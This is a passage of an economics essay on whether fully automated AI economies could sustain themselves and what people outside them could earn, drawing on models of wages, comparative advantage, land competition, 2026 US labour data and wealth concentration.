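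The article assumes full automation but otherwise keeps today's technology. In its scenario, humanoid robots replace physical workers and data centres supply the thinking. A robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time, so it does the work of about four people. At $30 an hour, it produces about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces 130 workers. The figure of 130 relies on Carlsmith's (2020) estimate that about one quadrillion calculations a second may be enough to match a human brain.

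With these costs, the economy could double in about a year. The table converts the article's growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row includes the effects of the rows above it.

| Months for the economy to double | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed day and night | Plants never stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and compute cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
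| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Owners consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

If it costs ten times as much as assumed to replace labour, the doubling time with plants staffed day and night rises from 11 months to about 18 months, before the later adjustments.

Depletion matters more for fuel than for metals. Copper ores have fallen from about 2 per cent copper in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today, and mines might need two or three times as much capital per tonne over the next few doublings. But mining is such a small part of the economy that this barely affects growth, and aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Building the capital for an economy four times as large, however, would use up most of the remaining oil reserves.

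The table probably understates how much replacing fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time. Its third row allows for the replacement by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction need, which gives 12 months. But the article's direct model of an all-electric economy gives about 17 months with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and batteries, before any allowance for construction or consumption. The solar estimate also assumes only four hours of battery storage, which the article's author has since agreed is not enough.

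Construction delays slow growth substantially at these speeds, because a half-finished factory ties up materials that could have added to growth elsewhere. The table is based on the assumption that materials are tied up for an average of one month in equipment and six months in buildings. Because materials arrive throughout a project, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If materials were tied up for an average of two years in buildings and six months in equipment, the economy would still double in about 18 months.

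Consumption has the largest effect on growth. The last row sets consumption using a standard formula for how a planner would divide output between enjoyment now and later, and consumption at that level cuts growth by 40 to 50 per cent. Real owners could consume much more or much less.

In these calculations, machinery would make up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent today, and construction nearly 20 per cent, compared with 5. The United States has far too many shops and offices, and too few foundries, to make this shift quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* calculates the fastest transition for each sector with household consumption held fixed, and finds that it takes several years. However, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* adds ways to speed up production, including cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and manufacturing methods from earlier decades, and arrives at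 a doubling time of four to eight months.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also estimates that fully automated factories could replicate themselves about once a year with current physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches the same figure, but it uses the same kind of input–output tables and so adds little independent support. These estimates assume that machines can do all the work, so they are not evidence that anyone can build a closed automated economy. They are good evidence that land, metal and energy would not prevent such an economy from sustaining itself.

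### Chips as a bottleneck

Critics of the calculation think advanced chips would be the hardest thing to double every year. Making them takes extremely complex machines with long delivery times, and more money may not speed things up much. The shortage might appear only at the fourth doubling. The article's author replies that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that a sector with long lead times can start from a larger base. But the author admits not having studied chips in detail, and says a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader sector.

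The small share of capital is not very reassuring, because a table of average purchases by industry doesn't show that ordinary engineering firms can't make more of ASML's machines. Older kinds of chips would be easier to produce in bulk but would use more power for the same work.

The number of chips the economy needs depends mainly on how much compute it takes to replace a worker. Under the central assumption that one eight-chip server can replace 130 workers, replacing all of America's roughly 160 million workers would take about 10 million H100s. The world already has 15 to 20 million, so if that assumption is right, the shortage is of software and robots that can do the work.

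But plausible estimates of the compute needed to match a brain span four orders of magnitude. If the true figure is 100 times the central estimate, replacing the American workforce would take about a billion H100s, at least 50 times the world's stock. The capital cost per worker would rise from about $3,300 to $330,000, nearly five years' pay at the $70,000 a year that the article assumes. In that case the critics would almost certainly be right, at least until developers found ways to run the same systems on less compute.

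### Where robotics stands in 2026

The humanoid robots of 2026 fall well short of what these estimates require. They cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, because manufacturers build them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. Tesla hopes eventually to sell its Optimus robot for less than $20,000. Prices below $100,000 are plausible in mass production, according to the article, because the parts resemble those of a car.

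The main obstacle is probably the robots' limited ability rather than their price. A $200,000 robot that could do the work of four people would pay for itself in about nine months, and employers would be eager to buy it. Manufacturers still make few of them, which suggests that the robots can't yet do the work. The article acknowledges that current models may lack dexterity and intelligence, but expects advanced AI to solve both problems easily.

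That expectation matters more than any of the article's cost figures, and it is much harder to check. Better AI can improve how robots plan and move, and can help engineers design better hands. It is less clear how quickly this would produce a robot that can repair a pump in a flooded mine or replace a worn bearing in another robot. A closed economy would need machines for all such jobs, including the rare and awkward ones. But those machines need not all be humanoid robots. A self-driving lorry automates deliveries better than a robot in the driver's seat, and owners could redesign mines and factories to avoid tasks that are hard for machines.

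### Automation that reduces investment

Some economists have built models in which automation leaves an economy poorer. One of the best known is "Robots Are Us", by Laurence Kotlikoff, Seth Benzell, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs. In the model, as Kotlikoff explains it in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, young people either write computer code or work as priests, and the old live on their savings. A new technology then makes code last longer. Programmers' wages go up, people leave the priesthood to write code, and the whole economy booms.

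Code that lasts also accumulates, so programmers eventually have to compete with code written by earlier generations, and their wages fall. The young can then save less, while the old spend everything they have before they die. With less saving there is less capital, and the economy can end up poorer than it would have been without the better code.

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, present a simpler version in which workers use ordinary machines and robots produce the same goods without workers. When robots improve, savers invest in them instead of in the machines that make workers productive, so wages fall.

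In one model, ordinary machines earn a third of the income in the firms that use them, and the young save a third of their wages. If robots already in use become twice as productive, total output immediately rises by 22 per cent, but wages fall by 29 per cent. Saving falls by the same proportion, so the next generation has 29 per cent less capital, and output settles about 1 per cent below where it began. People consume 41 per cent more when they are old but 29 per cent less when they are young, which leaves them worse off by the model's measure of lifetime welfare. With the same assumptions about machines, the harm disappears if the young save more than half of their wages.

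The results of both models depend on where savings come from. In both, only young workers save, so lower wages reduce investment. The owners of capital are old people who spend all of it. *Automation, stagnation, and the implications of a robot tax* tests this assumption. It finds that automation does not produce lasting growth when wages are the only source of investment. If the same economy instead has a single representative household that also saves from its capital income, growth can continue indefinitely, even without further technical progress.

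Kotlikoff defends the assumption that owners consume their capital by arguing that older generations in rich countries show little sign of caring much about the next one. This may be reasonable for ordinary pensioners, but it describes the likely owners of a closed automated economy badly, because companies reinvest profits whatever the age of their shareholders, and the very rich can't spend most of what they have. Kotlikoff suggests that such owners would move their wealth abroad for their heirs to spend gradually. One country might then lose capital, but the world would keep it for as long as the heirs left it invested. Owners become less likely to consume their capital as ownership becomes more concentrated.

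In the most elaborate version of their model, even Sachs and colleagues find that robots don't have to make people worse off. Small improvements in robots do, but beyond a certain threshold the economy may grow without limit.

### The loss of mass markets

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) comes closer to Ford's objection. In the model, consumers buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, as their income allows. To mass-produce a good cheaply, a firm needs a team of skilled staff whose salaries stay the same however much it sells, so it needs a large market. When AI replaces these staff, firms save their salaries, but the middle class that bought the luxuries disappears.

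Some owners lose their businesses and others get richer. Suppose each worker can earn 10 units of income from unskilled work, and each good on a long list sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to mass-produce. If AI has replaced the skilled staff and the government redistributes nothing, every worker buys the first 10 goods. The owners who make those goods earn 0.5 on each sale, or 5 per worker in total, while the owner who makes the twelfth good earns nothing.

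If the government takes half of all profits and shares the money out equally, each worker receives 3.3 units and buys 13.3 goods. The owner of the twelfth good can sell it again and earns a profit of 0.25 per worker after tax. But the profit of the owner of the fifth good, who could already sell to everyone, falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the owners' total profit falls from 5 to 3.3.

Saint-Paul finds that this holds generally in his model. The owners as a group earn most when they use AI and share nothing, more than they would if a ban on AI preserved the middle class. Luxury producers have a reason to support a basic income or a ban, but producers of necessities can outbid them for political influence. The one exception he finds is that a ban can win if owners care enough about keeping their firms in business, apart from the profit. So the collapse of consumer society in his title is compatible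 with higher profits for the owners who remain, and the owners' need for customers protects outsiders less than it seems to.

The result depends on three assumptions. The model has no investment, so firms can't earn anything by supplying one another with new machines. The owners in it are so few that their own purchases don't matter, and mass production for them alone would be unprofitable. People also keep earning wages from unskilled work, so necessities always have buyers. Under full automation without redistribution, even that market would disappear, and owners could make money only from one another's spending on consumption and investment, which Saint-Paul leaves out.

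The cost of setting up production is a difficulty for a small closed economy. A modern chip factory can't shrink to serve a few thousand people, whereas the input–output estimates assume that every industry can expand or contract in proportion. Owners would have to make do with simpler chips or find a use for a whole factory's output, which they would have if they wanted millions of robots and large data centres.

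### Would owners want such an economy?

Owners could be independent without explosive growth. In the two-product economy, owners who consume half the output live well indefinitely even though the economy never grows. Weak links that slow growth therefore don't necessarily make owners dependent on other people. That depends on whether the remaining human tasks are essential and whether the owners and their families could do them themselves.

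The ability to double output every year doesn't give anyone a reason to do so. People who already have everything they want may prefer to stop building factories. Owners would need a goal beyond ordinary consumption to keep reinvesting on a large scale. They might want to settle other planets, cure ageing, or remake the world to suit a religion or ideology, and there is no obvious limit to the resources that remaking the world could take.

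Rivalry could push even contented owners to reinvest. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* describes two hypothetical countries of equal size whose economies could both grow at a continuous rate of 80 per cent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. After five years, by the same arithmetic, it would produce seven times as much, and could probably afford a much larger army. Companies competing for market share and individuals competing for status would face similar pressure, though a company can fall behind without being conquered.

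This kind of competition would also make it harder for owners to be generous. An owner that gave half of its surplus to outsiders would grow more slowly, and if it had rivals, it would fall behind them unless all the owners agreed to share or someone could force them to.

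## What could people outside such an economy still earn or trade?

Owners with nothing to spare for gifts might still hire outsiders, because they would get work in return. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than them at every task. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its advantage is larger at some tasks than at others. A venture capitalist who types faster than anyone else still hires a secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals. Smith argues that the supply of chips is also limited at any given time, so their owners would put them to the most valuable uses and pay people to do the rest.

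### One person and one chip

Suppose that in an hour a chip can write 100 reports or, by controlling a robot, do 10 repairs. A person can write one report or do one repair in the same time. The chip is faster at both, but its advantage is much smaller in repairs.

In an example where chips are scarce and a report sells for $10, an hour of chip time can produce 100 reports worth $1,000. If the owner uses that hour for 10 repairs instead, each repair costs $100 in lost report sales. The owner would therefore pay up to $100 an hour to a person who can do one repair in that time, compared with the $10 that person would make by writing one report an hour.

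Now suppose factories can make as many chips as anyone wants, and a chip-hour costs $2 to supply. Competition lowers the price of a report to 2 cents and the price of a repair to 20 cents. Nobody will pay a person more than 20 cents for a repair, so the person can earn at most 20 cents an hour.

Someone earning 20 cents an hour isn't necessarily poorer than someone earning $100. In both cases, an hour's pay buys one repair or ten reports. Whether 20 cents is enough to live on depends on the price of food, land and energy. If a meal costs $5, the person earning $100 can buy 20 meals with an hour's pay, while the person earning 20 cents has to work 25 hours for one. But if robots have also brought the price of a meal down to 1 cent, 20 cents buys 20 meals.

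Smith denies that cheap, abundant AI would undermine his argument. He says a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for AI, so diverting it to a minor task means giving up more and more value. That is true only while chips are scarce. An owner who can get another chip-hour for $2 doesn't have to take one away from a $1,000 job. Smith thinks chips may well stay scarce, and cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Chips are scarce in 2026. But a closed automated economy that doubled its output every year or two would have to expand chip production at the same pace, and its owners would then have much less reason to hire anyone.

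Minor costs of employing people also matter more when the wage is 20 cents. An employer has to train and supervise a human repairer and keep the site safe for people, and may decide the saving isn't worth the trouble. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects more generally that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail too far from the conditions it was meant for. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks and still face mass displacement and a collapse in pay.

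### Wages below subsistence

A wage is below subsistence if a person can't survive on it. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that comparative advantage does nothing to rule this out. He considers an AI that can replace workers in every task, so that running more copies of it has the same effect on wages as adding more workers. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, machines and land. With exponents chosen for illustration, it might be:

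output = technology × labour^0.6 × machines^0.3 × land^0.1

In a competitive market, the hourly wage equals what one more hour of labour adds to output. If AI increases the supply of labour a thousandfold while the number of machines stays the same, wages fall by 94 per cent, and someone who earned $30 an hour earns about $1.90. If machines also increase a thousandfold, wages fall by half, to $15, because the amount of land stays the same. Technology would then have to become twice as productive to bring the wage back to $30.

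Landowners do much better, because rents rise 500-fold when labour and machines both increase a thousandfold. An hour's wage then buys half as many goods as before, but only a thousandth as much land. Better technology wouldn't change how much land a wage buys, because in this formula it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. People who rented land to grow their food would need ways to grow it on far less.

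Barnett thinks wages could rise or fall at first. Companies might add AI systems much faster than they build railways and factories, which would depress wages, but faster innovation might more than offset this. In the long run, he expects technology to approach physical limits while the number of AI systems keeps growing until each earns only what it costs to run. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence because workers starved and labour became scarce again. If AI systems needed less energy than people, they could keep working for less than people need to live on, so human wages could stay below subsistence.

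Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These odds don't follow from the formula. With the exponents above, if land is the only constraint and technology stands still, labour and machines would have to grow a trillionfold before wages fell by 94 per cent. That would take 40 years even if both doubled every year. But rents would make food unaffordable for many people long before then.

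His prediction is about wages, not living standards. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they would have other income, such as from investments.

Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Smith accepts that comparative advantage would not protect people if AI competed with them for energy. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he wrote that the real economic danger was AI taking the land and energy that people need, and he called for some kind of limit on data centres. He also gives two examples of distant buyers outbidding local people. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left nearby households short, and growing cash crops in India probably worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s.

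### How much automation before wages fall?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh model production as many tasks that differ in complexity. People can do all the tasks, while machines can do only those up to a certain complexity, which rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one doesn't make up for neglecting another.

At first, people work only on tasks that machines can't do, and wages are high because those tasks limit how much the economy can produce. As machines become able to do more tasks, people move into the few that remain. Eventually there are more people than there is work for in those tasks, and some go back to work that machines can also do. Everyone's wage then drops to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

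The table uses the paper's formula and starting values, and holds the number of machines fixed. It sets both output and wages to 100 at the start, when machines can do 61 per cent of tasks.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 46 | 67 | 96% |
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

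Wages reach their lowest point when machines can do just over four-fifths of the tasks. So wages could collapse well before full automation, while owners still need some people but don't have to pay them well.

In practice investors would build more machines, which would make people scarce again and raise wages. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. With their parameters, wages rise indefinitely if machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks always remain. If automation is any faster, wages collapse and don't recover.

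The crucial assumption is whether tasks ever run out. If human work has no upper limit of complexity, machines may keep advancing forever without finishing. But human brains have finite computing capacity, which suggests that there is a limit. In that case machines reach it in a finite time, and wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest. The paper simulates several possibilities:

| Assumption | Wages |
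| --- | --- |
| Machines take over 1% of remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| A burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year |
| Full automation takes 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before it is complete |
| Full automation takes 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
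| Machines take over 1% of remaining tasks each year, but production also needs a fixed resource such as land | Peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after about 25 |

The fixed resource in the last row receives only a tenth of all income, but adding it makes wages fall instead of rising permanently. It limits how much investment is worthwhile, so the number of machines can't grow fast enough to keep people scarce. This simulation doesn't include faster innovation. In a separate version of the model, automating research raises both wages and the returns to capital.

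Korinek and Suh also consider jobs that society reserves for people even though machines could do them, such as judge and priest. Enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages growing. But that wouldn't help people outside a closed automated economy much unless its owners wanted many humans in such jobs.

The size of the collapse is less certain than its direction. The model assumes that one unit of capital does as much as one worker in any automated task, and a different ratio would produce a different fall from the same starting point. The model also doesn't calculate a subsistence wage, so it doesn't show whether people could live on what they earned.

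### Wages that stop growing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work and that compute grows without limit. Under these assumptions, machines eventually take part in all work that is essential to growth, such as producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, may still be done only by people, but only because wages there are too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

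In Restrepo's model, nobody can earn more than the value of the compute needed to replace them, which is why the repairer could earn at most 20 cents. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve repairs for people in the model, because a trading partner that is big enough makes both goods and sets their relative price. One repair trades for 10 reports because a chip can make either 10 repairs or 100 reports.

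In this model, wages remain positive but stop growing while the economy keeps expanding, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Suppose all the world's workers together can do as much as a billion chips. Workers receive half of total income when there are a billion chips and 1 per cent when there are 99 billion, although each worker's pay is the same in both cases.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI, work as they did before and produce more than they were earning elsewhere. An efficient market would already have taken that opportunity, so total wages must be at least as high as they would be in the zone.

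This guarantee applies only to total wages, so many individuals could still lose. It also compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute, and workers may have been earning much more than that for decades by the time AI can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after the collapse, 36 on the scale used above, equal what people would earn without machines. The same fall would be consistent with Restrepo's argument.

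Land and energy are a more serious problem, as Restrepo acknowledges, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for both. He replies that AI would help to increase the supply, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from land would still rise. But wages could fall even as that total rose, leaving workers who own no land worse off.

### Could outsiders trade with one another?

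Restrepo's zone is a formal version of a common suggestion, that people the owners no longer hired could work for each other. The million people living beside the automated mines could still grow food, repair houses, teach children and look after the sick, and their skills would be as useful to their neighbours as before. If the owners ignored them completely and left them all the land and equipment they used to have, they could live roughly as they did before AI.

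A city of a million people outside the automated economy could bake its own bread, but it couldn't make its own computer chips or most of its medicines, and its tractors would need fuel and spare parts. To buy these from the automated economy, residents would have to sell it something. If the owners don't want their labour, residents may have only land, minerals or water left to sell. A household could sensibly sell its field to pay for medicine, but if enough households did so, the city could no longer feed itself.

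The owners could outbid even people who never trade with them. Suppose a family rents a hectare of farmland and sells its harvest to other outsiders for $3,000 a year. After paying for seed and fuel, it can afford $1,000 in rent. An AI company wants the same hectare for solar panels and will pay $10,000, so the family loses its livelihood. If the family owned the land, it could lease it to the company and be much better off, at least while food is available elsewhere.

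If AI companies want most of the farmland in the region, food becomes more expensive for everyone. A farmer with the same costs would have to sell the harvest for $12,000 to afford the new rent, so food prices would have to quadruple for any land to stay in farming. Outsiders trading with one another could not earn the extra money, because their customers would all be short of money too. Landowners could pass on some of their new rent by hiring their neighbours, but they might choose to spend it on cheaper goods from machines instead.

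Some competition of this kind already exists. In London, data centres' demand for power has delayed some housing. But a shortage of farmland would take far more competition than this, and automation could increase the supply of food and energy faster than AI companies increased their demand for them.

Outsiders would need legal rights as well as physical resources. They would need secure title to land and water, and courts willing to enforce it against someone much richer. They would also need permission to generate electricity and to use seeds, medicines and machine designs, which patent holders could otherwise withhold or charge for. Owning land might not be enough if property tax rose with its market value, since a farmer who earned $2,000 from a field couldn't keep paying the tax if the field's value rose tenfold. A law that reserved some land and energy for human use would protect tenants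 as well as owners. Smith expects most governments to take some step like this before people starve.

### The comparison with horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whose comparative advantage didn't save them. The US horse population fell by 85 per cent from its peak of 21 million, which would leave about 3 million. Horses were still better at pulling than at anything else they could do, but pulling no longer paid for their upkeep.

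Suppose a horse does $1 worth of pulling a day and costs 60 cents a day to keep. A lorry then does the same work for 40 cents. Nobody will pay more than 40 cents for the horse's work, so its owner loses 20 cents a day by keeping it. Halving the cost of its feed might not help if stable rents go up.

Smith describes a similar change in American cities. Horse feed became cheaper, but horses also needed urban land for stables and people's time to care for them, and once motor vehicles arrived, that land and time were worth more in other uses. Cheap food would likewise not be enough for people who couldn't afford anywhere to live.

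*On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, though far fewer than before the car. People may likewise keep jobs in sport, entertainment and companionship, because customers want a human to do them. But no economic law guarantees that there will be enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay enough.

The comparison between people and horses fails in several ways. Horses didn't own the fields they worked in or receive the income from their work. They couldn't set up their own farms and trade with each other when their owners no longer needed them. Owners also decided how many foals to breed, so the number of horses could fall quickly as demand fell. People can own land, shares and homes, and can organise and vote to defend them. These differences matter only as long as people keep their property and political power. The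 comparison would be much closer for a tenant with no savings in a country that ignored its voters.

### The labour market in 2026

Workers in the United States receive a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947. Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, discussed this at Yale University in November (*Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*, 2026). He put labour's share of national income at a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market* (2026).

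The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gives the same number, but the bureau's series covers only the output of businesses outside farming, not all national income. The bureau had first estimated 52.9 per cent for that quarter, as Nordqvist's *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (2026) reported in August. In early November it gave 53.0 per cent for the third quarter and called that the lowest on record, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That could be true only if the bureau had meanwhile revised its second-quarter figure upward, so a change of a tenth or two of a percentage point means very little.

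Most of the long decline in labour's share of US output came before companies could use generative AI. The share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent for decades after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. It has averaged about 55.6 per cent so far this decade, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), which summarises a report by Fortune. AI could explain some of the further drop to 53 per cent, which was especially steep over the past year. But Barr attributes the long-term decline to technological change in general, market concentration and workers' weaker bargaining power, and says that part of it comes from how the share is measured.

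Workers' hourly compensation rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent. When pay grows more slowly than productivity, the labour share falls, but this is very different from wages falling below subsistence. It is closer to what Restrepo's model predicts, in which labour receives a shrinking share of a growing total, though many other causes could produce the same pattern.

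Federal Reserve Governor Barr thinks AI could further reduce labour's share of income. If a few developers captured most of the returns, their owners and managers would become much richer, and large companies could afford the best systems and would take business from smaller firms. In a better outcome he described, competition makes AI cheap and small language models are enough for many businesses. He said competition had so far kept access fairly broad (The Tribune, *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, 2026).

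Barr said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, and had made some workers more productive and created some new occupations. But he saw signs that it was replacing workers in some sectors, particularly younger and less experienced ones. He expects replacement to be fastest in tasks with clear rules and predictable results, which employers often give to beginners.

Weak hiring of young people is hard to interpret, though. Companies worried about the economy usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, and that affects people looking for a first job more than it affects older workers. To blame AI, researchers would have to find that young people were doing worse in occupations where AI can do much of the work than in similar occupations where it can't. Even then, the cause might be that employers had hired too many people in the AI-exposed occupations a few years earlier.

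Unemployment shows little sign of mass displacement. It was 4.2 per cent in September, low by historical standards. Employers laid off 1.6 million people that month, about as many as in August, while 3.4 million people quit. People are less likely to quit when they fear they won't find other work. Job openings rose to 7.5 million.

Job growth, on the other hand, has been weak. Employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024. In September 2026 they added 29,000, about a third of what economists had forecast. Automation could explain this, but so could a shortage of new workers. The National Foundation for American Policy estimates that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025, according to UA.News. A smaller workforce would explain why unemployment has stayed low despite weak job growth. Displacement by AI should have raised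 unemployment, unless the people affected stopped looking for work.

Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that AI could eventually displace 6 or 7 per cent of jobs if it raises productivity by 15 per cent. In a workforce of roughly 160 million, that is about 10 million jobs. Around 5.3 million Americans already leave or lose a job every month, so the labour market handles that many departures in two months. But most of those people move to jobs much like their old ones, which someone whose occupation had disappeared couldn't do. Barr said that workers have time to adjust if the change is gradual, but that many won't manage to if it is quick.

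## Would a small share of a very large economy be enough for everyone else?

People who could no longer earn a living might still live on what they own. Even a tiny share of all productive wealth would be worth a lot in an economy that had grown a thousandfold. Whether it would be enough depends on how much people own when their wages fall, what return they get, and what food and housing cost by then.

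### Who owns productive wealth now

Income inequality in the United States fell slightly between 2022 and 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's survey report *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), but wealth inequality seems to have risen. The median net worth of the richest tenth of families rose by 31 per cent after inflation, to $3.6 million, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households* reports that the median for all families rose by only 2 per cent, to $215,900. Average wealth rose by just 7 per cent, so the total wealth of the richest tenth must have grown by less than 31 per cent. The median for households headed by someone under 35, who would have the longest to live without wages, fell by 23 per cent to $33,000.

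The kind of assets people own also matters, because a house doesn't earn more when AI improves. Two-thirds of families own their home, with median equity of $230,000. Only 56 per cent own any shares, even counting retirement accounts, and half of those families own less than $77,400 worth.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the distribution of publicly traded shares among American households in 2023. The last column converts this distribution into the average holding per household in each group.

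| Wealth group | Share of all stock held by households | Average holding, if the national average is $100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Richest 1% | 54% | $5,400 |
| Next 9% | 39% | $433 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $15 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | $2 |

The richest tenth therefore held 93 per cent. CNBC's *The wealth of the top 1% reaches a record $52 trillion* puts their share of company stock and mutual funds at just over 87 per cent in mid-2025. The difference probably comes from different definitions or revised data, since the richest were quickly getting wealthier in those two years.

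The richest 1 per cent held 31.9 per cent of all American wealth at the end of 2025, the most since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*. The speed of the increase is less clear. CNBC reported a share of 29 per cent for the second quarter of 2025, barely more than the 28 per cent of 2000, while The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind* reported 31.7 per cent for the third quarter. The share is unlikely to have risen that much in three months, so the Federal Reserve had probably revised its estimates. In the Straits Times article, which came from Bloomberg, the University of Mannheim economist Moritz Kuhn said that inequality had become "a race between the housing market and the stock market".

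Americans who own no shares at least live in the same country as most of AI's owners and could vote to tax them. Most of the world's people can't, because the five leading developers all belong to American companies. Poor countries have often begun to industrialise by making cheap goods for export, and The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* warns that robots could close off that path.

Trammell makes the same point using growth theory. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines made their underused workers much more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, this advantage would disappear, and a country with a twentieth of America's capital per person would keep roughly a twentieth of America's income per person, however fast both grew. Oil or good land would help some countries, and the Gulf states are already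 attracting data centres. But income from natural resources is only about 5 per cent of the world's total, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

### How a shrinking share can buy more

Suppose a group earns a return r on its wealth and spends a fraction c of that wealth each year. Its wealth then grows at r − c. If all the wealth in the economy grows at g, the group's share changes at the difference between the two rates:

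growth rate of the share = r − c − g

For example, outsiders might hold a tenth of all wealth in funds that earn 20 per cent a year, and spend 4 per cent of that wealth each year. The owners hold the other nine tenths and reinvest all their returns, so the whole economy grows by about 20 per cent a year. The outsiders' share then shrinks by 4 per cent a year and halves about every 17 years, but their wealth and spending both grow by 16 per cent a year.

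| Years | All wealth | Outsiders' wealth | Outsiders' yearly spending | Outsiders' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 17 | 3,200 | 160 | 6.4 | 5% |
| 35 | 102,400 | 2,560 | 102 | 2.5% |
| 52 | 3,276,800 | 40,960 | 1,638 | 1.25% |

After 52 years the outsiders have lost seven-eighths of their share but spend about 4,000 times as much as they did at the start.

The outsiders' share halves every 17 years at any growth rate, as long as r equals g. If both were 5 per cent, the share would fall at the same rate, but outsiders' spending would rise by only 1 per cent a year. A falling share is therefore a poor guide to living standards unless the growth rate is also known. The share falls only because outsiders spend a larger fraction of their wealth than the owners do. If the owners also spent 4 per cent of their wealth each year, the outsiders' share would stay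 at 10 per cent.

Lower returns reduce outsiders' share of the economy more than spending does. If outsiders earned 10 per cent a year on their wealth and spent 4 per cent of it, their wealth would grow by 6 per cent a year, but in an economy growing at 20 per cent their share would halve every five years. If most of their wealth were in houses that returned 3 per cent, the same spending would also make them poorer in absolute terms.

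The early years are also difficult for people who start with little. A family with $77,400 in shares that spends 4 per cent of it a year has about $3,100 to live on in the first year. At 16 per cent growth, that amount would take about 20 years to reach $82,200, today's median family income, so the family would have to sell shares to live on in the meantime. A family with the median net worth of $215,900, all of it earning 20 per cent a year, would run out of money in under four years if it spent $82,200 a year. To keep its wealth from shrinking, it would have to live on less than about $43,000 a year.

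Today, people who have spent their savings can work and save again. Without wages they would have no way to rebuild their savings, and Trammell suggests that governments might have to limit how fast people with little wealth can spend it.

### Why ownership might concentrate further

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, thinks Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

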